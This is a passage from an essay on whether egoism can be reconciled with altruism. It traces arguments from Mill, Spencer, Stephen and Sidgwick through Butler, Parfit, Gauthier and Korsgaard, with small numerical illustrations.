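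The ranking also affects the bargain Edgeworth was offering the egoist, because the people he placed lowest in the order of evolution would have the most to gain from remaining egoists. With a capacity of 2 for X and 1 for Y, and λ at 0.5 for both, X would ask for four fifths of the good and Y for only half. When both are perfectly impartial, X gives up a third of what he wanted as an egoist and Y gives up two thirds.

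## Mill, Spencer and their critics on social progress

Edgeworth's egoist has to change his own desires. John Stuart Mill and Herbert Spencer claimed more broadly that society gradually removes the conflict between self-interest and the interests of others. People would grow up wanting what is good for everyone, and would seldom have to sacrifice much for it. Mill expected schools, laws and habits of cooperation to bring this about. Spencer expected it to come from evolution, which he thought included changes of character that parents pass on to their children.

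### Mill's feeling of unity

In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill asked what could move a person to promote the general happiness. He thought that people acquire their moral feelings, and that training can make them feel guilty about almost anything. Someone who realises that his guilt comes only from his upbringing may shake it off, an effect Mill called "the dissolving force of analysis". Mill therefore thought that utilitarian morality needed support from a natural feeling, and he found it in the desire to be in unity with other people.

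Mill gave several reasons why this desire should grow. Equals can live together only by taking account of everyone's interests, so they get used to doing it. People who work together share an aim, and while the work lasts each of them feels the others' interests as his own. Political reform abolishes the privileges that allow one class to ignore another's happiness. And everyone has a reason to encourage the feeling in others, since even a person who has none of it is better off if his neighbours have it. Parents, teachers and public opinion therefore strengthen even its weakest beginnings. Mill wrote that a person in whom the feeling was perfect would never want an advantage that the rest did not share. He imagined a society that taught it from infancy, as earlier societies had taught religion. He worried less that the feeling would be too weak in such a society than that it would leave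 too little room for individuality.

A dishonest shopkeeper does better among honest people than among thieves, so even a town full of egoists might pay for a school that taught honesty. If the school worked, the next generation would contain fewer dishonest people, and society could improve without giving any adult a selfish reason to reform. Cooperation is a less reliable support for impartial morality, because it mainly teaches people to care about those they work with. Soldiers in one regiment may feel strongly united with each other but feel no unity with the enemy.

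Mill admitted that in most people of his time the feeling was much weaker than their selfish feelings, and that some lacked it altogether. He claimed only that those who have it do not regard it as a superstition they would be glad to lose. That gives Bloggs a reason to keep whatever sympathy he has, but it gives someone without sympathy no reason to develop it.

The critic and historian Leslie Stephen (1832–1904), a disciple of Mill in his youth, objected in *The Science of Ethics* (1882) to how some utilitarians explained kindness. On their account, we come to love people because we associate them with our own pleasures, much as a miser first wants money for what it will buy and then wants the money itself. Stephen argued that this would make self-sacrifice a mistake. A person who gave up his happiness for a friend would be pursuing a means to happiness when he knew it could not make him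 happy, and clearer thinking ought to cure him of this.

Stephen proposed a different sequence, in which common interests first lead people to act together and keep common rules. Once this is a habit, they can begin to feel each other's happiness, and this sympathy prompts acts that interest alone would not. He allowed that the habit might produce only a "fictitious benevolence", like that of a surgeon who loves operating and feels nothing for his patients. But he thought that sympathy, where it does arise, is a real motive that does not rest on confusion. This addition strengthens Mill's argument because it explains how the temporary unity of people at work could become a lasting concern for each other.

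### Why Spencer put egoism first

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer devoted four chapters to egoism and altruism, defining altruism as action that benefits others instead of oneself. The book was the first part of the ethics that he planned as the end of his multi-volume philosophy of evolution. He published it out of order because he feared his health would fail. In the preface, he warned that he had argued separately for conclusions that are untrue when read in isolation.

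Spencer began with egoism because, he argued, a creature must live before it can act. If everyone put keeping others alive before keeping himself alive, everyone would die, leaving nobody to help. He added that life has advanced because each creature bears the consequences of its own nature, so that the well adapted prosper and leave more offspring while the badly adapted dwindle. He concluded that any arrangement that shields the inferior from the results of their inferiority works against progress. He never withdrew this harsh doctrine in the later chapters.

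He then gave examples of people who harm others by neglecting themselves. A mother goes on breastfeeding longer than her strength allows, becomes an invalid, and can no longer look after her other children. A clerk keeps writing through the cramp in his fingers until he cannot write at all, and his aged parents sink into poverty with him. He argued that constant sacrifice also spoils those who receive it, as when a generous family gives way to its greediest member. Very unselfish people, he added, often die young, stay unmarried like the sisters of charity, or wear out their health and have weak children, so selfish natures make up more of the next generation.

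A utilitarian can accept nearly all of this. The mother should have stopped sooner for her children's sake, and the clerk should have rested for his parents' sake. These cases show that looking after oneself is often a means of helping others, but they give Sidgwick's soldier no reason to leave his post. The point about descendants is different because it limits how unselfish a population can become if character passes only from parent to child.

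### Why he thought altruism equally necessary

In the next chapter Spencer argued that self-sacrifice is as old as self-preservation. He counted even the division of a single-celled creature as altruism, because the creature gives up its own body to form two others. Animals that do too little for their young leave no descendants, so every species loses its most selfish members as well as its most unselfish. In birds and mammals, care for the young comes with feeling. He thought that in human beings this family feeling extended first to the clan and tribe and later to unrelated fellow citizens.

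Spencer also tried to show how much each person's comfort depends on the good character of others. Customers who leave their bills unpaid raise the price for everyone else. A man's child falls ill from the foul gases of a choked drain, which a dishonest builder laid under the supervision of a careless or bribed surveyor. Illness, stupidity and war among his neighbours harm him in similar ways. Spencer extended the argument to foreign trade, since a country suffers when its customers become poor.

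These cases have the weakness of Mill's point about neighbours. The father with the sick child has a strong interest in honest builders, but the builder has already kept the money he saved on the drain. Spencer's argument from the direct rewards of kindness is stronger. He said that people who do favours in the hope of a return usually get back about what they gave, while those who are kind without thinking of a return make friends who help them without keeping count. Like Sidgwick, he thought that people tire of selfish pleasures, and he added that as they get older they can enjoy many things only through the enjoyment of others. This is an argument for a change of motive, since the largest rewards go to people who were not seeking them.

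### Why neither can be pure

Spencer rejected pure egoism in one sentence, on the grounds that society would dissolve if everyone satisfied every desire regardless of others. He spent the rest of the chapter on pure altruism, which he thought was the same, or very nearly the same, as utilitarianism. He argued that because each person's happiness is a tiny part of the total, anyone who aims at the total must in practice ignore his own.

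Spencer argued that sympathetic pleasure needs some other pleasure to respond to. He imagined a cluster of warm bodies, each of which generates heat and receives it from the rest. If they all stop generating heat and rely on what the others radiate, the whole cluster goes cold. Algebra gives the same result. Suppose that two people are alike, and that each one's happiness u consists of a pleasure p of his own plus half of the other's happiness. Then u = p + u/2, so u = 2p. Sympathy doubles their happiness if each has a pleasure of his own, but if p is zero, u is zero too.

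Spencer added that people cannot give away many pleasures, such as those of winning a game or making a discovery. He also argued that if everyone were purely altruistic, each person would have to be extremely unselfish when giving and extremely selfish when taking what others had given up.

He concluded that people must always be more egoistic than altruistic, since a pleasure shared in imagination is usually fainter than the original. The inference has a gap, because many people can share one pleasure. If ten friends each feel a fifth of a bride's happiness, together they feel twice as much as she does.

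Sidgwick replied in *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880), a review in *Mind*, that Spencer was attacking the wrong people. Spencer's arguments, he wrote, might count against the pure altruism of the Positivists, the followers of Auguste Comte, but not against the sober and guarded altruism of Bentham and his school. Sidgwick included Mill among the Positivists on this point.

This seems right. In Edgeworth's terms, a utilitarian has a coefficient of sympathy of 1, whereas a pure altruist would give himself no weight. The size of humanity makes no difference, because Bloggs only has to weigh his own pain against Jones's, not against everyone else's combined happiness. If Bloggs would lose 10 units and Jones would gain only 5, a utilitarian would tell Bloggs to keep the bottle.

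Spencer concluded with a compromise, in which people achieve the general happiness mainly by each pursuing his own, and achieve their own happiness partly by pursuing everyone's. He thought history was moving this way, because workers who sell their labour under contract assert their own claims more firmly than serfs could, and respect the claims of others more. But someone who accepts this compromise still has to decide in each case how far to favour himself.

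### How conciliation is supposed to come about

Spencer called the end of that balancing conciliation, and his model for it was parenthood. He wrote that even among some of the simpler vertebrates, parents labour for their young because they want to, with no sense of sacrifice. Human parents mostly act from love rather than obligation, and people without children often long for them. He expected concern for fellow citizens to become equally spontaneous, though never as strong.

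Spencer explained the growth of sympathy by its balance of pleasure and pain. A sympathetic person enjoys the pleasure he sees around him and suffers from the pain. Spencer held that a faculty cannot develop past the point where it brings its owner more pain than pleasure. Suppose that a man's neighbours show 20 units of pleasure and 30 of pain. If he feels a tenth of each, his sympathy brings him a net 1 unit of pain, and if he feels a fifth, it brings him 2, so he will grow callous. If the neighbours' lives improve to 40 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, a tenth brings him a net 3 units of pleasure and a fifth brings him 6, so his sympathy can grow.

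The process then reinforces itself, because more sympathetic people cause less misery and relieve more of it, which makes still more sympathy bearable. Spencer expected it to be very slow, because several sources of misery must decline first. War hardens people and forms habits that will outlast it, many people find regular work unpleasant and fail to provide for the future, and a growing population presses on the food supply. He also predicted that as people had less to hide, their faces and voices would express more, and others would become better at reading them.

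Spencer next appealed to a general law of adaptation. He claimed that any activity compatible with life can become pleasant if circumstances require people to keep doing it. Social life requires people to help one another, so he concluded that helping will become a pleasure that they seek, though they will not help for the sake of the pleasure. He compared them to the miser, who thinks about the money and how to get it and hardly at all about the delight of owning it.

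Spencer also expected fewer occasions for sacrifice. Few people would need help, and those who enjoyed all their own activities would not want others to take over any of them. Sympathetic people would refuse gifts that hurt the giver. Spencer saw the beginnings of this in honourable businessmen who would not take what the other side offered to give up. There would still be children and aged parents to care for, some public work to do, and accidents such as fires, floods and shipwrecks. Chances for rescue and self-denial would be so rare and prized that considerate people would leave some for others. Altruism would mostly consist of enjoying the happiness of others, which requires no sacrifice.

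Conciliation therefore affects both sides of Edgeworth's comparison between Bloggs's loss and λ times Jones's gain. Growing sympathy raises λ, while the pleasure of helping and the decline of misery reduce the loss. If the loss becomes small enough, λ times Jones's gain will exceed it even when λ is modest. Edgeworth took Spencer to be describing the growth of pure utilitarians, but Spencer's end state does not require them. People who are only moderately sympathetic would behave well there because they would lose little by doing so.

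The account of sympathy has one serious weakness even as psychology. Sympathy responds to the suffering people see, and they can see less of it by moving away. A man in a pleasant suburb may become very tender towards his neighbours while the slum across the river stays as it was. Spencer's balance of pleasure and pain would then be favourable for him and give him no motive to improve the slum.

### Inheritance and culture

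Spencer's argument also required each generation to keep what the last one had gained. He accepted natural selection, but he also believed that using a faculty strengthens it, that disuse weakens it, and that children inherit part of the change. On this view, parents who exercised their sympathy in a peaceful society would have children born with slightly more of it, who could then develop it further. Edgeworth's theory of a brain stocked with ancestral pleasures drew on the same idea.

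Biologists have since rejected the idea that acquired traits are inherited. August Weismann argued from 1883 that changes in the rest of the body do not reach the cells from which offspring develop, and Spencer spent part of his old age disputing this. Research in genetics later supported Weismann. A mother does not give her child kinder genes by practising kindness all her life. Natural selection can still favour sympathy, under conditions that modern models try to specify, but only if sympathetic people leave more descendants than others, and Spencer himself had explained why the most self-sacrificing people tend to leave fewer.

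If people pass on sympathy by teaching and example instead, much of his account survives. Stephen had already argued in 1882 that a society can develop while its members' inborn constitution stays the same, because it accumulates experience, skill and capital, and stores much of this in its language. Spencer's balance of pleasure and pain can operate within one lifetime, so a person may harden in war and soften in peace. Children who grow up among gentle people may learn gentleness in a few years rather than over many generations. Teaching even removes one of Spencer's worries, since a nun who runs a school has no descendants but may influence the character of a thousand children.

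If every child starts with much the same nature and has to learn kindness afresh, Spencer can no longer guarantee that human nature will go on adapting until it fits social life completely, which he thought it irrational to doubt. One generation of war or bad schooling may undo the work of several. The law of adaptation also loses its main support. A society can train people to perform a duty, and to praise those who perform it, without making the duty enjoyable. If there are inborn limits to how much people can enjoy helping strangers, requiring them to help will not remove those limits. The theory that remains is close to Mill's, with a useful addition from Spencer about the conditions in which sympathy can grow.

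### A forecast and a policy

Spencer promises harmony only in a future society, whereas Edgeworth suggested a policy that an individual could start now. Spencer's reasoning counts against that policy. He wrote that life would be intolerable if, with misery as widespread as it was, everyone felt it keenly and constantly. In the example above, the man whose neighbours suffer more than they enjoy becomes less happy with every increase in his sympathy. An egoist who believed Spencer would therefore develop only about as much sympathy as his surroundings made pleasant.

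Edgeworth could answer that an egoist can choose his company, and that the benefits Spencer found in friendship are available today. Those benefits give the egoist a good reason to become fond of some cheerful people, but little reason to care equally about strangers whose lives are miserable, as a utilitarian must.

In his review, Sidgwick also questioned the forecast. He complained that Spencer had moved too quickly from claiming that evolution increases the amount of life to claiming that it increases the amount of pleasure. Spencer had not refuted the pessimists, who held that life brings more pain than pleasure. Sidgwick also doubted that a code for an ideal society would help much with present problems, even if that society was certain to arrive. He had already denied in 1874 that ethics is primarily about what people ought to do in an ideal society. Now he added that the ideal was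 far off, and that the best route to it might at first lead away from it. For example, a country that disbanded its army because the perfect society will have no armies might be conquered.

Spencer replied that he had not set out to refute pessimism, but that the law of adaptation was evidence against it, because as people adapt to their circumstances, the things they have to do bring more pleasure and less pain. He defended the use of an ideal by arguing that anyone who judges a policy by its effects on people as they are assumes that they will not change. He compared Sidgwick's method to that of a mother who quiets a crying child with a sweet without considering what sort of adult she is forming. He accepted that immediate effects matter, but thought that people should also consult the ideal from time to time.

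This is a fair answer for legislators, since laws shape character and people change. But an ideal of future society is only as good a guide as our knowledge of where society is heading, and most of Spencer's confidence about that came from his belief in the inheritance of acquired traits. His answer also gives an egoist no reason to work toward a future he will not live to see.

### Sorley's four limits

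In *On the Ethics of Naturalism* (1885), W. R. Sorley, a young Cambridge philosopher, accepted that evolution makes individuals social but denied that it could fully reconcile egoism with altruism. He named four limits: competition continues, people have different and conflicting degrees of altruism, altruism of interest is not the same as altruism of motive, and altruistic feelings are weak.

Competition is a problem for Spencer because two people often want something that only one can have, such as a post or a prize. He could reply that its most painful form, the struggle for food, would fade as fertility declined. Birth rates have fallen steeply since his day. He could add that both sides usually gain from trade, and that sympathetic rivals would want each other to be treated fairly. But he insisted that the able must go on profiting from their ability however far life evolves, so he could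 not let competition end, and the losers would still go without what they wanted, though they may be pleased for the winners.

Conflicts of loyalty arise because people care about their families, their countries and humanity to different degrees. A father with one dose of medicine may have to choose between his own child and two strangers. A defender of Spencer can say that wider sympathy starts with affection for the family, and that trade has made nations depend on one another. But wider sympathy need not ever become as strong as the family feeling it came from. If a man gives his friend a coefficient of 0.5 and a stranger 0.05, doubling both still leaves the friend with ten times the stranger's weight. Spencer knew how sharp the contrast could be, for he complained of men who listened approvingly to sermons on unselfishness every Sunday and then hired themselves out to kill foreigners.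 His better reply is that choices like the father's will become rare as fewer people need help, though greater affection will make the remaining ones harder.

The distinction between interest and motive applies to people who do one another good without caring about one another, as honest traders may. Spencer was aware of it, saying that kindness brings its full reward only when it is genuine and describing a final state in which people think only of the pleasure they give. Stephen's account of how common rules make room for sympathy explains how traders might come to care about one another, but it does not show that they must. They may deal fairly for generations because their customers are watching, and still cheat whenever nobody can see.

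Spencer said that the altruistic feeling now feeble and occasional in the best people will become strong and habitual in everyone, since whatever the best human nature can do is within the reach of human nature at large. This doesn't follow, just as the existence of great sprinters doesn't show that everyone could become one. It also fits badly with his case against pure altruism, which relied on the claim that imagined feelings are normally fainter than real ones. If that claim is true, people's own pain will always trouble them more than other people's does, yet in the chapter on conciliation he predicted that sympathetic feelings would become almost identical to the originals.

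A better defence is that weak feelings are enough when sacrifices are small. This defence covers most of daily life in Spencer's future, but not the fires and shipwrecks, which he admitted would never stop. Someone who goes back into a burning house to save others may lose his life, so he needs very strong sympathy.

### Stephen on the cost of virtue

Stephen's objection is more damaging because he shared so many of Spencer's premises. He was an evolutionist, and he agreed that pleasure must roughly coincide with what preserves life. But he distinguished what preserves the individual from what preserves society, and held that an instinct essential to the race may harm the individual who has it. He said that morality exists because it is useful to society, and that a person's reason for acting morally has to come from his own feelings. Social life has formed those feelings, but they need not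 be the ones that best serve his happiness.

The Spectator's *Mr. Leslie Stephen's "Science of Ethics"* (1882), an unsympathetic review that praised the book's fairness, reported Stephen's view that a sensible bad man has good selfish reasons to behave as well as the average person of his age and class, but almost none to wish to be better. A highly virtuous man would be miserable for a time if he fell below his own standard, but he might well silence his remorse and decide that he had been right not to throw his life away. Stephen still expected that there would be martyrs, because he thought that people do what is easiest for them, given all their feelings, and that some find it easier to give up their happiness than to abandon others.

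Spencer could concede all of this about the present, since he promised conciliation only at the end of the process. One could also use Stephen's own book to reply that the average standard rises, and that self-interest then takes people further than it used to. Stephen observed that people often judge others by a stricter standard than they keep themselves. Even the most sensual man wants his daughters to be chaste and tries to stop his sons from becoming drunkards. Religious minorities inclined to persecute others had to argue for general toleration to escape persecution themselves. Because each person wants the others to be better, the public rule becomes stricter than ordinary conduct, and conduct may follow. Behaviour that once seemed merely eccentric can become what every employer and customer expects.

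But somebody has to go first, and the first tradesman to refuse a fraud that his whole trade practises may lose money and be bankrupt or dead by the time the others follow. Under Spencer's forecast, such losses end only if there is a last improvement, after which nobody needs to be ahead of anyone else. Stephen thought there was no last improvement, because people who solve one moral problem develop new capacities and then face new and wider problems.

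## Can an egoist choose to care about others?

Edgeworth wrote that an egoist may have the power to cultivate a desire for the general good, but his theory of the nervous system left that power vague. A plan to cultivate this desire might make no sense, because someone who takes up kindness for his own benefit might never become kind. Even if the plan makes sense, it might be too hard for most people.

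### Why self-love is not enough

Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections", which are desires for things such as food, honour, revenge or a friend's good. He pointed out that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. He thought that happiness consists in getting things we already desire in this way, so a man whose only desire was to be happy would have nothing to be happy about.

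Butler also denied that benevolence conflicts with self-love more than other desires do. An ambitious man wants honour, a benevolent man wants other people to do well, and neither is aiming at his own happiness. Both enjoy succeeding, but Butler thought the benevolent man is better off if they fail, since he at least knows that he tried to do good. A thing is also no less good for me because others benefit from it too, as with air and sunlight.

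This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that kindness must make people miserable, but a utilitarian needs more. An ambitious man can give up his ambition when it starts to ruin his health, but a utilitarian has to care about everyone as much as himself, however much it harms him. And if Jones drinks Bloggs's bottle of medicine, Bloggs can't, whereas both can enjoy the same sunlight.

Later philosophers used Butler's remark about the stone to argue against psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, sets out the argument, which Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson named "Butler's stone". It holds that people feel pleasure only because they wanted some external thing and believe they got it, so pleasure cannot be all they want. This premise is too strong, because people can enjoy things they never wanted. Hooker (1986),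 in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, mentions someone who comes upon a dramatic sunset and likes it without ever having wanted to see one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a person who enjoys helping must want something, but it could be power over the people he helps. So Butler showed that an egoist usually needs other desires, but not that benevolence must be one of them.

Sidgwick turned the point into practical advice. He argued that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too strong, and called this the fundamental paradox of egoistic hedonism. A man who goes hunting and keeps thinking about how much he is enjoying himself never quite catches the spirit of the chase. Sidgwick thought the pursuit of pleasure was self-limiting rather than futile, so a sensible egoist will put his end out of sight for much of the time.

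Hooker describes a card player who keeps asking himself whether some other activity would be more fun. He would enjoy the game if he stopped asking, and he would only need to stop for an afternoon. But an egoist faces a further difficulty, because some desires make a life rewarding only if they are sometimes strong enough to override self-love.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates this with a writer called Kate, whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. Because she cares so much about her work, she finds it rewarding, but she also often works until she collapses and is then very depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. Kate's best available life includes some acts that she knows are bad for her.

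### How a means becomes an end

Kate already loves her work, but Edgeworth's egoist has to acquire a love he lacks. The standard account of how this could happen came from David Hartley (1705–1757), an English physician. In *Observations on Man* (1749) he argued that feelings which often occur together come to trigger one another. A child gets food, comfort and play from the people around him, so he comes to feel pleasure at the sight of them. He gets more of these things when they are cheerful, and praise when he shares, so their good mood becomes pleasant to him too. Eventually he wants them to be happy without thinking of what it will bring him. Hartley explained the love of money in the same way.

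This suggests that Bloggs could start doing favours because they pay, and wait until he wants to do them for their own sake. Leslie Stephen thought that a concern for others that developed this way would be a kind of mistake, like the miser's, and that clear thinking ought to cure it. Hooker has an example that answers this objection. You are in prison for life with two cellmates you don't care about. You see that your days would be much more pleasant if you did care, so you ask the prison psychologists to make you care, by hypnosis or whatever else works. You want to acquire the desire so that your own life will go better, but what you will then desire is that their lives go better.

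Hooker adds a test for telling the two apart. Someone who wants a painful operation for his health will stop wanting it once he learns it won't help. But your concern for your cellmates does not vanish when you discover that their good conflicts with yours. It now has "a life of its own", though it may still fade or yield to treatment. Clear thinking would remove it only if it rested on a belief that their happiness was useful to you, and it no longer does. The encyclopedia notes that a psychological egoist would have to show that such desires soon disappear once they are no longer connected to the agent's welfare, and that nobody has produced evidence of this.

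Hartley's mechanism is biased because it attaches concern to the people who supply the pleasures, and a stranger in another country supplies none. Concern also has other sources. May cites experiments in which children as young as fourteen months helped a person who seemed to need it, which is early for them to have learned that helping benefits them. An egoist may therefore start with some concern for others that he did not have to acquire.

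### The price of a real change

After twenty years in the cell, you get a chance to escape, but only by greatly harming the other two. If you really care about them, you may pass up your freedom, which is a very bad result for someone who took up caring to make his own life better. If you stop caring as soon as you can escape, it looks as though you never cared about them at all. Anyone who plans to become altruistic for selfish reasons has this problem, because if the plan works, he will sometimes act against his own interest.

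An egoist would benefit from a concern for others that switched off whenever it was about to do the egoist more harm than good. Hooker thinks that most of us can't fine-tune our desires in this way, and he quotes J. L. Mackie's remark that dispositions "cannot be switched on and off" according to what we calculate on each occasion. Neither gives evidence for this psychological claim, and affection does sometimes fade when a friend becomes a burden.

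But a concern can have a limit and still be real. Someone with a coefficient of sympathy of 0.5 will bear a loss of 10 units to spare a friend a loss of 30, but he won't bear a loss of 20 to do so. He cares about the friend, since he accepts a net loss to himself in the first case. His concern would be a sham if he gave way at every net loss. So an egoist can choose how much to care about others, but he can't be altruistic at all without some chance of ending up worse off.

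The obvious reply is that he should look at his life as a whole. Suppose that a coefficient of 0.5 towards the people around him would bring a young man friendships worth 40 units over his lifetime, but would once lead him to give up 10 units, as Bloggs might. He also has a one in a hundred chance of being in the position of Sidgwick's soldier, who loses 50 units by dying at his post and saves his comrades 400, which adds an expected loss of half a unit. On balance he can expect to gain 29.5 units from the change, so he would be foolish to refuse it.

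Now suppose that he is unlucky. He counts his comrades' 400 units as 200, so he stays at his post. He has already enjoyed the friendships and can't lose that benefit by running, and he gains nothing by staying. His prudent decision at twenty has led him to an act that is about as imprudent as an act can be.

### Acting irrationally for good reasons

Parfit worked out what a believer in the self-interest theory, which he calls "S", should say about this. S is a form of rational egoism on which it is also irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Parfit calls someone *never self-denying* if he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Such a person may love his family and often act from love, but never when he believes that doing so will be worse for him overall.

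A person who never acts against his own interest can be worse off for it, even if he never miscalculates. Parfit imagines that he is such a person and that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver would take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only when they arrive. Parfit knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. He can't lie convincingly either, so the driver leaves without him. Parfit would have been better off if he were someone who kept his promises even when doing so was worse for him.

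Parfit denies that S condemns itself, though this seems to follow. Under S, each person's aim is a life that goes well, not a disposition never to deny oneself. If another disposition would make their life go better, someone who accepts S has most reason to acquire it and would be irrational not to. Kate can therefore believe S and say that she acts irrationally when she overworks, since she could stop, but that she herself is not irrational, since she could stop only by weakening the desire that makes her life worth living. Parfit calls this rational irrationality.

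So far the egoist has changed only his motives. Parfit also considers people who can become trustworthy only by changing their beliefs, because they cannot bring themselves to do what they think irrational. If nobody could deceive anyone, it might be best for everyone to stop believing S. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it gives everyone who accepts it reason to make himself believe another theory. Being self-effacing would not show a theory to be false. It would be odd if we had better not believe the truth about how to live, but Parfit sees no reason to assume that the truth is simple.

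Self-effacement is much harder to carry out than the change of desire in the prison cell. You can remember why you asked the psychologists for help and still care about your cellmates. But a sick man who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy must also forget having paid, or he will know the belief is worthless. Parfit says the same is true of beliefs about rationality. This helps Edgeworth, who asked the egoist to acquire a desire rather than a belief. It also explains why Sidgwick's convert is unstable. If he still believes his own interest is the reasonable end, he will remember that belief when the sacrifice is large enough.

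### Kavka and Gauthier

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the name "reconciliation project" to the attempt to show that morality and self-interest agree. In a 1984 essay of that title, he set a more modest goal than Sidgwick had. He tried to show that living morally is prudent for most people in a society whose sanctions work reasonably well, not that every moral act is in the interest of whoever performs it. Like Kate's defence, his argument concerns a way of life rather than single acts.

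Kavka also pointed out a limit, which he called group egoism. Members of a strong group need to deal honestly with one another, but not with a weaker group that can neither help nor harm them. On these grounds, prudent and honest people in a rich country may owe nothing to a poor one.

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, tried to prove something stronger in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He considered agreements that leave everyone better off if all keep them, although each person would do better still by breaking his own word. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks his word whenever that pays. A *constrained maximiser* keeps such agreements with people who are disposed to do the same, and otherwise looks after himself. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* puts the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the most utility one can get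 in practice from dealings with others. Second, it is rational to act on that disposition once one has it.

The first step depends on how well people can read one another. Gauthier thought we are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge our dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose that two people who both keep an agreement get 2 units each, that two who make no deal get 1 each, and that someone who cheats a trusting partner gets 3 while the partner gets 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat deceives one of them.

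A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. He gains a unit when he meets his own kind and they recognise each other, and loses a unit when a cheat fools him. A straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained one does better if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

To benefit from their constraint, constrained people must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as likely if they make up only a tenth. The first honest person in a population of cheats can only lose by being honest.

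In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit returned to Gauthier and observed that an egoist would do even better to *look* trustworthy, and cheat when it was safe, than to be trustworthy. Gauthier's answer was that people are translucent, meaning that they sometimes give themselves away. This assumes that people can't always hide their intentions, but some people are very good liars.

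Even if Gauthier's argument worked, his constrained maximiser would keep his bargains but need not care about the people he makes them with. As far as we know, Jones gave Bloggs nothing in return for the promise of medicine, so there was no mutual bargain to keep. Gauthier therefore argues for becoming trustworthy, but not for becoming the sort of person Edgeworth had in mind. His argument does bear on whether a chosen disposition can justify the acts that come from it.

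### The bomb and the coconut

Gauthier said that an egoist can choose to care about others, and Parfit disagreed. In Parfit's best case, you and I are on a desert island and cannot deceive each other. You have a bomb, you have made yourself into someone who always carries out his threats, and you use this to keep me as a slave. My only way out is to become someone who always ignores threats, and to let you see it. I do this, and you leave me alone. Then one day you forget that I ignore threats, and you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If I act on my new disposition, we both die. It was rational for me to become someone who ignores threats, but it is surely not rational to die rather than hand over a coconut.

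At first Gauthier accepted that it was. He later revised his view, saying that one should act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed the story. Suppose the disposition saved my life some time ago, so acquiring it was certainly good for me, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, I should still refuse to give you the coconut.

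Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interest. This handles the coconut case, but he would have to give up his conclusion about promises. Being trustworthy is useful to me while I negotiate, but if I can then break my promise quickly and secretly, it would be best for me to lose the disposition just long enough to do so.

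Gauthier also argued that if we accept a policy, we can't consistently reject the acts it requires. He was defending nuclear retaliation by a country whose rational threat to retaliate had failed to deter an attack. Parfit replies that the policy requires the *intention* to retaliate, and that the retaliation itself is an unwelcome side effect. Kate's collapses are a similar side effect of the passion her books need, and she would be delighted to have the passion without the collapses.

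But Edgeworth doesn't need Gauthier's second step. He said that the egoist has a motive to *cultivate* a desire, and this can be true even if some of the acts the desire leads to are irrational by the egoist's own standards.

Gauthier also defended his theory of rationality by arguing that it would be better for us to believe it than the ordinary one. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are useful by its standard. Parfit adds that a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie, which would make the belief useful but still false.

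In later essays Gauthier stopped trying to derive cooperation from maximising. *Rational Deliberation*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected papers, reports that he came to think the orthodox theory of rational choice was mistaken. He wanted to replace it with one based on cooperation and on outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Someone who accepts the new theory has a reason to cooperate, but an egoist will want to know why he should accept it.

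### Reconciled or replaced?

Suppose Bloggs goes through with the change and later gives up his medicine because he wants Jones to recover. The egoist who made the plan may no longer be there to enjoy the result. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, asks what makes a person an egoist and considers two answers.

One answer is that an egoist has desires of a certain sort. Bernard Williams suggested identifying egoistic desires by whether the person himself appears in a description of what he wants. Korsgaard objects that this test counts the wrong desires as egoistic. A remorseful man may want himself to suffer, and an artist may want his own paintings to make the world more beautiful, but neither is seeking his own good in any ordinary sense. Still, on any version of this answer, the new Bloggs is no longer an egoist, because what he wants is Jones's recovery.

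The other answer, which many economists would give, is that an egoist weighs all his desires, whatever they are for, and chooses what would satisfy them most overall. On that view Bloggs can remain an egoist, since Jones's recovery is now one of the things that satisfy him. But this reconciles egoism with caring about others too easily. A man who ruined himself for strangers would count as an egoist as long as he wanted to do it badly enough. Hooker makes the same complaint about the view that a person's good consists in getting what they most want. If I relieve your pain because I want to more than anything, and as a result suffer intense pain every day for the rest of my life, I have not done what is best for myself.

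The label matters less than what Bloggs still believes. If he is like Kate, he thinks that each of his sacrifices, taken alone, is irrational, but he would not undo the change even if he could, because that would make his life worse. He has got what the egoist wanted on terms the egoist accepted, so "reconciled" seems a fair word. The soldier is different. If he could take a pill at his post that removed his concern for his comrades, the young man who made the plan would want him to take it. If the soldier refuses it, he is acting for someone else's sake against the wishes of his earlier self, and "replaced" is the better word.

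This will happen more often as the coefficient of sympathy rises. An egoist who plans his own conversion would therefore stop raising the coefficient when a further increase would leave him worse off, and the argument so far does not show that this point is 1.

A utilitarian may also have reason to stop short. Parfit argues that most of our happiness comes from acting on strong particular desires, such as love for certain people and the wish to do good work. If everyone became a pure do-gooder, always trying to make the whole world go better, people would seldom act on these desires, and total happiness might be lower. So both the egoist and the utilitarian may recommend warm friendships, though they would choose them by different standards. The utilitarian asks which motives are best for everyone, so he has no reason to leave out people whose company is unpleasant.

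### What practice can change

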